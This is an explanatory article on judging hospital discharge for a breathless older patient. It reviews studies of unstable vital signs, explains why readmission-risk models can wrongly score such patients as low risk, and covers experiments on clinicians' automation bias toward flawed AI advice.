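In the Boston pilot of 2016, 13% of patients were readmitted to the same hospital within 30 days, whether or not they had rated their shortness of breath at 4 or more. But patients gave those ratings at admission, so the ratings are weak evidence about the risk for patients whose breathing is still poor on the day they leave.

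### Which vital signs count as unstable

Vital signs have an advantage over symptoms because hospitals already record them for nearly everyone. The usual limits come from research on pneumonia. *Instability on hospital discharge and the risk of adverse outcomes* (Halm, Fine and colleagues, 2002) set limits for five vital signs in the 24 hours before discharge and also counted confusion and inability to eat or drink. Among 680 patients, 10.5% of those with none of these problems died or were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 13.7% with one and 46.2% with two or more.

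Nguyen, Makam and colleagues (2017), in *Vital Signs Are Still Vital*, dropped the last two items and applied nearly the same limits to 32,835 medical patients of all kinds discharged from six hospitals in north Texas in 2009 and 2010. At least one instability was present in 18.7% of patients.

| Vital sign | Unstable if, at any time in the last 24 hours | Share of Texas patients |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 37.8 °C or higher | 1.5% |
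| Heart rate | 100 beats a minute or more | 10.4% |
| Breathing rate | More than 24 breaths a minute | 2.5% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 90 mmHg or lower | 4.0% |
| Oxygen saturation | Below 90% | 3.2% |

The researchers used the most abnormal value of the day, so some of these patients may have had normal readings by the time they left. Nguyen and colleagues advise doctors against relying only on the last set of vital signs, because staff may take it in a way that favours discharge. For example, a nurse might repeat a worrying measurement until it looks acceptable.

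### The Texas results

The more instabilities patients had, the worse they did in the 30 days after discharge. The last two columns compare their odds of each outcome with those of patients who had no instability.

| Instabilities | Patients | Died or readmitted | Adjusted odds ratio, death | Adjusted odds ratio, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26,708 | 12.8% | 1 | 1 |
| One | 5,271 | 16.9% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
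| Two | 760 | 21.2% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Three or more | 96 | 26.0% | 3.9 | 1.4 |

The bottom row is uncertain because it covers only 96 people, 25 of whom died or were readmitted. The difference between the last two columns is much more certain, with a single instability doubling the odds of death but raising the odds of readmission by only about a fifth.

The adjustment covered age, earlier hospital visits, chronic diseases, blood results and length of stay, much the same inputs as readmission models use. Vital signs therefore seem to add information that these models lack, although how to combine them with a score is a separate problem.

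Whether an instability was new or already present on admission made no difference to patients' outcomes. This casts doubt on the common reasoning on the ward that a fast heart rate is less worrying if the patient arrived with it. About three-quarters of patients with a fast heart rate at discharge had also had one on admission.

Normal vital signs were only mildly reassuring. Of the 4,484 patients who died or were readmitted, 3,408 (76%) had no vital-sign instability when they left. Among those who died, the figure was about 65%. Having no instability had a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for death, while having two or more had a likelihood ratio of 3.0 for death and 1.5 for readmission. Patients with two or more instabilities still had only a 4.8% chance of dying within 30 days, because deaths were rare in the whole group.

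A hospital that tracks only readmissions can miss large differences in deaths. Among patients with two instabilities, 12.3% of those sent to nursing homes and similar facilities died within 30 days, compared with 1.6% of those sent home. Their readmission rates were almost equal, at 18.7% and 17.1%. The patients sent to facilities were presumably frailer, and some may have wanted less aggressive treatment, although the study excluded anyone discharged to hospice care.

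### The South Australian pneumonia study

The Texas researchers did not adjust for frailty, which could lead to both unstable vital signs and death. Sharma, Mangoni and colleagues (2025) adjusted for frailty and pneumonia severity in *Clinical Instability at Discharge and Post-Discharge Outcomes in Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*. They studied 3,984 patients who left two Adelaide hospitals between 2020 and 2023, and used the same limits as the Texas study.

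One in five patients (20.4%) left the hospital with an instability. Of these, 30.5% died or were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 19.8% of the rest. Their adjusted odds of death were 3.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.7 to 5.0), so frailty does not fully explain the link. For readmission, the odds ratio was 1.16. Its confidence interval (0.93 to 1.44) includes both 1 (no effect) and the Texas estimate of about 1.3 for any instability, so the two studies are compatible.

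Patients who die soon after discharge cannot be readmitted, so their deaths might hide a real link between instability at discharge and readmission. When Sharma and colleagues accounted for these deaths, the estimate rose only from 1.16 to 1.17 and was still not statistically significant. They suspect that readmission after pneumonia depends more on other illnesses, frailty and support at home than on whether the patient was stable at discharge.

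Among the individual signs, low blood pressure multiplied the odds of death or readmission by 4.5 and a breathing rate above 24 by 3.1, while a raised temperature made no difference. If a patient is short of breath, the breathing rate is therefore worth counting over a full minute. The study left out 693 patients, about 15% of those otherwise eligible, because their records lacked vital signs from the last 24 hours. In Texas, fewer than 1% of patients had missing readings, and the researchers treated those readings as normal.

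### Finding the cause before the patient leaves

Keane and Brennan (2025), in a review for the journal *Breathe*, recommend investigating shortness of breath by taking the patient's history first, then testing at rest, then testing during exertion. The doctor may learn a good deal about the 72-year-old from the history alone. The doctor needs to know how far the patient could walk a month ago, whether the breathlessness is better or worse than yesterday, and whether it wakes the patient at night.

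The table sets out the usual clues and checks. None of the clues is conclusive.

| Possible cause | Clues | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining fluid | Worse when lying flat, swollen legs, weight above normal | Examination, weight, lung ultrasound |
| Pneumonia | New cough, fever, confusion | Chest X-ray, blood tests |
| Clot in the lungs | Sudden onset, fast heart rate, swollen calf | Clot-risk assessment, then a CT scan if needed |
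| Worsening COPD or asthma | Wheeze, more phlegm than usual | Listening to the chest, response to an inhaler |
| Anaemia | Pale skin, recent bleeding | Blood count |
| Anxiety | Episodes unrelated to effort | The checks above, before settling on this cause |

After the resting checks, a nurse can walk the patient along the corridor with an oximeter on, then ask them to rate their breathlessness from 0 to 10. If the nurse records the distance, the lowest oxygen saturation and the rating, the next shift can compare later results with them.

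Ultrasound is the most promising of the checks for remaining fluid. Wet lungs produce bright vertical streaks called B-lines, which the examiner counts. *Prognostic Role of Sonographic Decongestion in Patients with Acute Heart Failure* reports on 208 patients. Investigators who did not know the clinical findings scanned them before they went home. Within six months, 18% had died of cardiovascular causes or returned with heart failure. A count above 15 predicted these outcomes best, with an AUROC of 0.80. That figure may be too high, because the researchers appear to have chosen the cut-off using the same patients' results.

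Hospitals also have no agreed limit for the number of B-lines at discharge. *The rise of point-of-care ultrasound in cardiopulmonary diagnostics*, a review, cites one finding of a sevenfold increase in bad outcomes with 30 or more B-lines at discharge, and another based on a limit of three in at least one zone on each side of the chest. A scan can show that the 72-year-old still has fluid to lose, but doctors should not base the discharge decision on the exact count alone.

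A rule that no patient may leave while short of breath would be hard to defend. It would have kept about a quarter of the Madrid patients in hospital even if it applied only to ratings of 5 or more, and some people with advanced COPD could never go home. Unstable vital signs do not justify automatically refusing discharge either. In Texas, 83% of patients with one instability neither died nor returned within 30 days, and Nguyen and colleagues say nobody knows whether keeping such patients longer would have made them stable. They recommend caution and close follow-up for patients with one instability, and think those with two or more should usually stay unless there are special circumstances.

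The doctor's findings should therefore decide whether the 72-year-old goes home. If a scan shows fluid, another day of treatment has a clear purpose, and the staff can repeat the walk the next day to see whether it worked. If the patient has been this short of breath for months and the checks find nothing new, going home with an early clinic visit may be better. If the breathlessness is new and still unexplained, the patient should stay while the doctor looks for the cause.

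## Why a model can rate a breathless patient as low risk

The software may be working as its developers intended when it labels the breathless 72-year-old low risk. Perhaps the model has no input for breathlessness, or its latest reading is from yesterday. The developers may have counted patients who died at home as not readmitted. Or past doctors may have kept nearly all such patients in hospital until they recovered, so the data include few examples of what happens when one goes home still breathless. Better records would correct some of these errors but not others, so it helps to know which one caused the low score.

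### No input for the symptom

Two patients with identical inputs get the same score. If breathlessness is not an input, as in LACE and the HOSPITAL score, the score reflects the average risk of past patients with the same inputs, whether or not they were breathless.

A model by Po and colleagues uses only age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and destination after discharge. Two men in their sixties with the same diagnosis group who go home on day three therefore get the same score, even if one of them is too breathless to cross a room without stopping.

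The model still reached an AUROC of 0.816, well above the typical 0.70. Much of that came from one category of stays, which the hospital had labelled as planned admissions or discharges. Of those patients, 74% came back within 30 days, many of them presumably by appointment. When the researchers removed these stays and refitted the model, the AUROC fell to 0.726. A high AUROC can therefore come from telling broad kinds of patient apart, so it is weak evidence that a model can distinguish between two people with heart failure.

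A hospital can test whether a model uses breathlessness by adding the symptom to a copy of the patient's record and recalculating the score. If the score stays the same, the model is not using it.

### Old and missing readings

Even a model that includes vital signs can miss a recent change. For example, Wang and colleagues gave language models first-day data that included only the median of each vital sign. These inputs don't change if a patient becomes breathless on day three, and a median can hide a few bad hours even on the first day.

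Staff record breathing rate less often than heart rate, blood pressure or temperature, even for patients with respiratory diagnoses, according to *A review of the literature on the accuracy, strengths, and limitations*, which compares ways of measuring breathing rate. Counting breaths takes time and interrupts other work. When staff enter a rate, it is often a rough estimate of 18 or 20.

Developers then have to fill the gaps. In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, a study of heart failure patients in Florida, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced missing numbers with the median and dropped any input that was missing for more than half of the patients. If nobody records that a patient is breathing 30 times a minute, this method fills in a typical rate.

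A model can also learn to treat a missing measurement as a sign of low risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. For 91% of them, the heart rate was recorded as zero, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model rated patients as lower risk if the result of a kidney function blood test was missing, probably because doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked healthy. A missing breathing rate also counted as low risk.

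Sometimes a data field is too empty to use. Po and colleagues could not include patients' earlier readmissions because that field was blank in 99.9% of stays. Recent hospital visits were the strongest predictors in a readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built from another hospital's data.

Staff can check whether old data explain a low score by comparing when each input was recorded with when the doctor made the finding. If entering today's breathing rate raises the score, the old value was at least part of the reason it was low.

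### Deaths and returns that go uncounted

Po and colleagues found that 233 patients died within 30 days of discharge. Of these, 128 had no recorded readmission before they died, so they counted the same as patients who recovered. This made little difference to the results, because the hospital had 8,536 readmissions.

Deaths without readmission can make up a much larger share of bad outcomes. *Electronic medical record-based multicondition models* covers 39,604 adults in Dallas and Fort Worth. Within 30 days, 12.7% were readmitted and 14.7% were readmitted or died, so about 790 people died without being readmitted. A model that predicts only readmission would count these patients, about one in seven of those with a bad outcome, as successes.

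The error is worst for signs that predict death more strongly than readmission, as unstable vital signs did in the Texas study. Suppose 100 breathless patients go home, 10 die there, and 18 of the others return to hospital. Among 100 patients with settled breathing, none die and 20 return. The breathless group has more bad outcomes, 28 against 20, but a lower readmission rate. A model fitted to these readmissions would treat breathlessness as slightly protective.

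Something similar may happen with age. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the odds of death were nearly twice as high at 86 as at 50, but in their readmission model, being 90 or older added only about 3% to the odds of readmission. They suggest several reasons, including that some very old patients die at home.

Developers can avoid the problem by predicting death and readmission together, as LACE does. *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients* instead used a registry to identify deaths and stopped following each patient at death. This keeps deaths from being counted as recoveries, but a high risk of dying still does not raise the readmission score. *Cross-sectoral follow-up after hospital discharge from a geriatric ward*, a trial protocol, adds days out of hospital as an outcome because death distorts that measure less.

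Returns can go uncounted too. *Factors associated with early 14-day unplanned hospital readmission* (Lo, Chang and colleagues, 2021) counted only returns for the same or a related diagnosis. Po and colleagues discovered during revision that their original outcome covered only days 15 to 30, which left out 4,465 of the 8,536 returns. They corrected it, but a model trained on the original outcome would have learned to treat everyone who came back in the first two weeks as a successful discharge. Patients sent home too early seem most likely to return in those two weeks.

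### What past decisions leave out of the data

A readmission model learns from patients whom doctors had already decided to discharge, so it estimates

P(return within 30 days | this record, and doctors judged the patient fit to leave)

where the vertical bar means "given". The doctor on day three needs a different probability:

P(return within 30 days | this record, breathless, and sent home today)

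In a hypothetical group of 1,000 past patients whose records are identical to the 72-year-old's, 100 are short of breath when doctors first consider discharge. The doctors keep 90 of these patients until their breathing settles and send the other 10 home still breathless. Of the patients who leave with settled breathing, 10% return, compared with 40% of those who leave breathless.

| Past patients | Number | Return rate | Returns |
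|---|---|---|---|
| Never breathless | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Breathless, kept until recovered | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Breathless, sent home | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 10.3% | 103 |

The model learns a risk of 10.3%. This matches the readmission rate of the 1,000 patients as their doctors treated them, so the model would pass a calibration test. But a breathless patient who is sent home has a 40% risk of readmission, almost four times as high. If doctors started sending all 100 breathless patients home because their scores were low, 130 of the 1,000 patients would be readmitted rather than 103.

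Adding breathlessness as an input may help less than expected. If the input records whether the patient was breathless earlier in the stay, it covers all 100 patients, 13 of whom were readmitted. The model would learn a risk of only 13%, because doctors treated most of these patients before they left. To learn the 40% risk, it needs an input that records each patient's breathing at discharge.

A hospital can check for this problem by counting how many patients in the development data went home with a given sign, such as breathlessness. If hardly any did, the score contains almost no information about the risk of discharging patients with that sign.

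### The asthma finding

In the mid-1990s, researchers used data from pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of data, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

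Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below the average. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, although they considered asthma a serious risk factor. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

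The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It could have corrected the asthma error, but it could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. It chose logistic regression instead, because people can read and change its weights.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted the same data with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. Doctors can inspect and redraw each curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, so making it readable did not reduce its accuracy.

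A readmission model could treat a record of lung disease or breathlessness the same way if such patients usually get extra care before they leave. But not every surprising result has this cause. Lo and colleagues found that, after statistical adjustment, patients who left with a feeding tube through the nose had 87% lower odds of returning. Before adjustment, tubes were slightly more common among patients who returned (14.3% against 11.3%), so the lower odds may be a by-product of the adjustment, though extra nursing care might also explain them.

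### Does a wrong low score correct itself?

Once doctors act on a score, they change the outcomes that the hospital will later use to judge the score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out when this can hide harm. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it.

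In one hypothetical example, a cancer centre reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Without it, these patients die sooner than they would have, as the model predicted. The model's AUROC therefore remains good even though its use has harmed patients.

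When doctors act on a wrong low readmission score, the model's measured accuracy tends to fall, because the score predicts a good outcome and acting on it makes the outcome worse. Suppose doctors used to keep all breathless patients in hospital until they recovered. Half had low scores and a 10% return rate, and the other half had high scores and a 30% return rate. With only these two scores, the AUROC is 0.66. If the doctors then start sending the low-scoring half home at once, and that half's return rate rises to 25%, the AUROC falls to 0.53. This agrees with a rule that van Amsterdam and colleagues derive: if the outcome is undesirable and everyone used to get the treatment, a fall in the AUROC means that using the model did harm.

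The error therefore produces evidence that the model is wrong, but a hospital can easily overlook it. If the extra harm consists of deaths at home, the low-scoring group's readmission rate may not rise at all. Breathless patients may also be too few to change the overall figures much. In the example of 1,000 patients, sending all the breathless patients home raises the overall return rate only from 10.3% to 13%, which a hospital might attribute to a bad winter.

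The AUROC can also fall when the score helps patients, because follow-up calls that prevent readmissions make high scores look like false alarms. A hospital that uses one score for both follow-up and discharge could be helping some patients and harming others, and both effects would lower the AUROC.

Shorter stays for low-scoring patients can also raise the AUROC. If these patients no longer need hospital care and extra days only expose them to infection, sending them home sooner would reduce their readmissions.

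Refitting the model on the new data would correct only part of the error. The estimated risk would rise from 10.3% to 13%, but without an input for breathlessness, the model would give the same estimate to every patient with the same record. With that input, it could eventually learn the 40% risk for breathless patients, but only from those who had gone home too early.

Missing data could make low scores persist. If doctors order fewer tests for patients with low scores, those patients' records will have more blanks, and a model that counts blanks as a sign of low risk will keep their scores low.

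Stable calibration would not show that the score had improved decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, acting on it has not changed outcomes, either because doctors treated patients as they had before or because the changes in treatment had no effect. The proofs cover a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In discharge practice, treatment usually varies between patients, so these results are more useful as warnings than as exact tests.

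### Unequal errors between groups

Po and colleagues' model performed worse for patients aged 65 or older (AUROC 0.751) than for younger ones (0.861). It was barely better than guessing for patients who went to other care facilities (0.539), compared with 0.825 for those who went home.

Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, tested several scores on 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. The table shows their results for LACE at the usual threshold of 10. The last row follows from the other three.

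| | Maryland, White | Maryland, Black | Florida, White | Florida, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients: returned | 11.1% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 17.1% |
| All patients: labelled high risk | 12.9% | 18.6% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Returning patients: labelled low risk | 72% | 63% | 71% | 60% |
| Low-risk patients: returned | 9% | 10% | 12% | 13% |

LACE missed a smaller share of the Black patients who returned than of the White patients who did, but Black patients it labelled low risk came back slightly more often than White patients with the same label. This can happen when one group has both higher scores and a higher return rate. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) note in *Emerging algorithmic bias* that applying one threshold to groups with different outcome rates inevitably produces some gaps in error rates.

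The Black patients also had more false alarms, and Wang, Weiner and colleagues suspect that some of these alarms were justified. People with poor access to care may put off going back to hospital even when they need to, and readmissions to hospitals in another state do not appear in the data. A model fitted to such records would give scores that are too low for some of the people who find it hardest to get help after discharge.

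The pattern also varies between diseases and models. Yeh and colleagues predicted readmission or death within six months in two types of heart failure. In patients whose hearts pumped out less blood than normal with each beat, the model missed these outcomes 22% more often among Hispanic patients than among White patients. A correction during training removed nearly all of that gap. The model for the other type missed fewer of these outcomes among Black patients than among White patients, but its test set had only about 280 people. Both models ranked patients' risk poorly, with AUROCs of about 0.6.

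*Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes four models that predict readmission after bowel cancer surgery, in 112,077 patients. All four had error rates that differed between racial groups, but they failed a common fairness test only for a mixed "Other" category, which made up less than 6% of patients.

### Drift

A model can also become less accurate as treatments, patients and record-keeping change. Davis and colleagues fitted models to operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and tested them every quarter until 2023, using 1.7 million operations in all. The models predicted death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, and the readmission model deteriorated most. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3% over the period.

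The researchers also tested a version that software recalibrated whenever its predictions drifted too far from the observed rates. The readmission model needed six corrections in ten years. These restored its accuracy and calibration, but its sensitivity ended up lower than at the start, probably because the corrections lowered the predicted risks while the threshold stayed at 8.8%, so more of the patients who were later readmitted fell below it. A hospital that recalibrates a score should therefore check its threshold too, or it may label more of these patients low risk.

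Drift affected some groups more than others. At the start, the readmission model's sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men. The difference in overall accuracy between the sexes grew over the decade, and the corrections returned it to about its original size. Differences between Black and White patients remained stable.

How much of a model a hospital must change depends on the kind of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a Polish study of intensive care, distinguishes "level drift", in which risks shift but the inputs keep their relative weights, from "structural drift", in which the weights change. Adjusting the baseline risk corrects level drift, as it did for Epic's model in Lucerne. Structural drift requires refitting the model. The Polish data showed mainly level drift, although the links between many individual inputs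 and death had changed. Structural drift would be a particular danger if doctors began discharging breathless patients sooner, because readmissions would rise mainly among people with heart and lung disease.

### Which errors more data would fix

More records of the same kind reduce random error, but they do not supply facts that nobody recorded.

| Cause of the low score | Would more of the same records help? | What else would help |
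|---|---|---|
| No input for the symptom | No | Recording breathing at discharge and refitting the model |
| Old or missing readings | No | Fresh measurements, with the time of each |
| Uncounted deaths and returns | No | Links to death registers and insurers' records |
| Too few patients in a group | Yes, if the outcomes are correct | Pooling data with other hospitals |
| Drift | Only recent records | Regular checks, recalibration or refitting |
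| Selection by past decisions | Only in part | Recording why doctors kept or discharged each patient |
| Changes caused by using the score | No | Comparing clinicians who see the score with others who do not |

Selection is the hardest problem to fix. In the example of 1,000 patients, only 10 went home breathless and four of them returned, so the 95% confidence interval for their return rate runs from roughly 17% to 69%. Data on 100,000 similar patients would include 1,000 who went home breathless and would narrow the interval to about 37% to 43%.

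Even that precise figure would describe only the patients whom doctors chose to send home. Doctors may have chosen those with the mildest symptoms or the most help at home. If the patients they kept had left at once, 60% of them might have returned, but no number of similar records would show this, because those patients all stayed.

Researchers can try to estimate that rate by comparing patients whom doctors kept in hospital with similar patients whom they discharged. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this type of model, which predicts the outcome under each possible treatment. A model of this type works for discharge only if the record contains everything important that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. If doctors noticed that some patients looked exhausted but did not write it down, the comparison will be biased.

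Assigning patients at random to leave or stay would remove this bias, but Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to obtain better data is usually unethical. Sending home patients whom doctors consider unfit to leave would be hard to justify. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour trials like Wake Forest's, which randomly choose which clinicians see the score, but such trials would not measure the risk of sending the 72-year-old home today.

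## How a score comes to outweigh a clinician's observation

A wrongly low score can harm the 72-year-old only if it changes what someone on the ward does. The doctor has seen the breathlessness, and the software does not prevent them from acting on it. In several experiments, however, clinicians made certain mistakes more often when they saw wrong computer advice than when they saw none. In others, they recognised the wrong advice and ignored it. No published experiment seems to have tested how a low readmission score affects discharge decisions, so most of the evidence comes from X-rays, written cases and other kinds of alert.

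### From the patient list to the discharge order

At a hospital that displays scores as Duke did, the 72-year-old already has a green label when the doctor opens the patient list on day three. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, two American hospital doctors debate how such information affects their thinking. One, Dr Patel, describes opening a chart and seeing an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before reading the history or examining the patient. Patel began to ask why the alert had appeared instead of what might be wrong with the patient. A green label could similarly lead the doctor to start by looking for a reason to keep the patient, rather than asking whether the patient is fit to leave.

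In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured how much radiologists' answers depend on whether they see an AI tool's answers before giving their own. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the tool's answers together with the image, and eight had to record their own answers first. When the tool marked a finding as present, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. Those who had answered first revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the tool disagreed.

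Seeing the computer's answer first does not always make decisions worse. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's opinion before forming their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors scored 75% without the model, and the model alone scored higher than that, so doctors who relied on it usually did better. Doctors probably give advice more weight when they see it early, which can help or harm depending on how good the advice is.

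The label can also shift the burden of proof. Once the team expects the patient to go home, a nurse who thinks the patient is still too breathless has to argue against the discharge plan. Patel felt pressure to "justify inaction" after an alert. After a low readmission score, a clinician would instead feel pressure to justify keeping the patient another day.

An experiment with chest X-rays offers some support for this. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in others that the results would be deleted. When the AI wrongly called a cancer-free X-ray abnormal, radiologists ordered a follow-up scan 86.0% of the time if told the result would be kept and 80.5% if told it would be deleted. The researchers suspect that agreeing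 with the AI feels legally safer when the record would show a disagreement. This pressure may be weaker at discharge, because a doctor who keeps a patient despite a low score has less reason to fear a lawsuit than one who sends a patient home despite a high score.

Pressure for beds favours discharge. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, a survey of 64 doctors, 73% said that bed availability was an important factor in deciding whether to discharge a patient from intensive care, and 95% said the same of the risk of readmission. When the ward is full, a low score seems to remove one of the main reasons to wait. It also seems to remove a financial reason, since a hospital that fears readmission penalties would otherwise have an incentive to keep a doubtful case another day.

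*Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge* proposes a screening program that could notify clinicians of "dischargeable" patients when the decision is clear. A doctor who received such a notice would have to decide whether to overrule it, even if the patient's breathing had changed since the program last ran.

### Following the score and ceasing to look

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for any. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared.

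The 72-year-old's doctor could make either error. In an error of commission, the doctor sees the patient stop for breath halfway across the room but signs the discharge because the low score makes the finding seem minor. In an error of omission, the doctor is reassured by the score and never asks the patient to walk, so the chart shows only a breathlessness rating of 0, taken in bed. An error of omission is harder to detect afterwards because nothing in the record conflicts with the score.

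*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation. This effect is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case as normal, so a low readmission-risk score may be particularly likely to produce it.

Clinicians can also look at the right information and still miss its meaning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". Participants in earlier experiments followed wrong advice even after opening information that was enough to reveal the error. A doctor could therefore open the 72-year-old's chart, fail to register a breathing rate of 26, and honestly report having checked the vital signs.

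### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues is the closest to a falsely reassuring score. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists did the first reading without AI and the other three with AI results that the researchers had invented, which were wrong for 12 patients.

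For four patients with cancer, the invented result was "normal". Without AI, the radiologists failed to order a scan for these patients 2.7% of the time. With the wrong result, they failed to order one 20.7% to 33.0% of the time, depending on which of three ways the researchers used to present it. These estimates are rough because only five radiologists remained in the analysis, so there were only 20 readings of the four X-rays under each condition. But the increase was statistically significant for all three presentations, and the same radiologists had recognised nearly all of these cancers before.

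In 2023, *JAMA* published a much larger trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan on how clinicians diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part online. Each read nine cases based on real patients, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD.

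Clinicians diagnosed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) notes that three of the cases used systematically biased models. One of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction. The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

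| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When predictions came without explanations, biased ones lowered accuracy almost four times as much as standard ones raised it. If these figures held in practice, a model would lower average accuracy once its predictions were biased for more than about one patient in five (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20).

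The loss came mainly from lower specificity, as clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. A low readmission score would instead encourage a doctor to overlook a problem, and the trial did not test that effect. The participants also worked from a web page and could not go back to the patient, whereas the 72-year-old's doctor can.

Training in AI may not stop doctors from relying too much on its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

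About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose advice contained the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap in those cases was about 28 points. Doctors offered error-free advice also chose the right leading diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases against 76.1%.

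But all the doctors in this trial had access to AI advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help rather than harm from the errors. The Michigan and X-ray experiments are better evidence of harm because they also measured how clinicians performed without AI.

### Explanations and warnings

Jabbour's team expected the explanations to expose the biased models. Each was a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. For patients over 80, a biased model might highlight areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the decline in accuracy. It fell by 9.1 points with the heatmaps and 11.3 points without them.

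Heatmaps, which show what influenced a model's prediction, add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap.

Written reasoning may work better than a coloured patch on an X-ray. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats and found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors identify and correct a language model's errors. A written claim such as "the patient has no fever" is easier to check, because a doctor can compare it with the chart.

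Neither kind of explanation would necessarily reveal that a readmission score is wrong. For the 72-year-old, an explanation might accurately list a short stay, normal blood results and no hospital visits in the past year. The doctor would find nothing in the list to correct, because the error comes from leaving out the patient's breathlessness.

Researchers have also tried warning doctors about the advice itself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that earlier countermeasures had little success. These included training users about automation bias, showing them examples of failures and prompting them to verify the output.

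A recent trial had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. All diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests. Beside each recommendation, this group saw a traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy, averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

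The cues may have encouraged doctors to think more carefully, but the traffic light also gave them new information about which answers were wrong. Some doctors may simply have followed the light instead of ChatGPT. The trial tested the cues together, so its results don't separate these effects.

The same method might fail for a readmission score. If three other models also lacked an input for breathlessness, they could also classify the 72-year-old as low risk, and the traffic light would be green.

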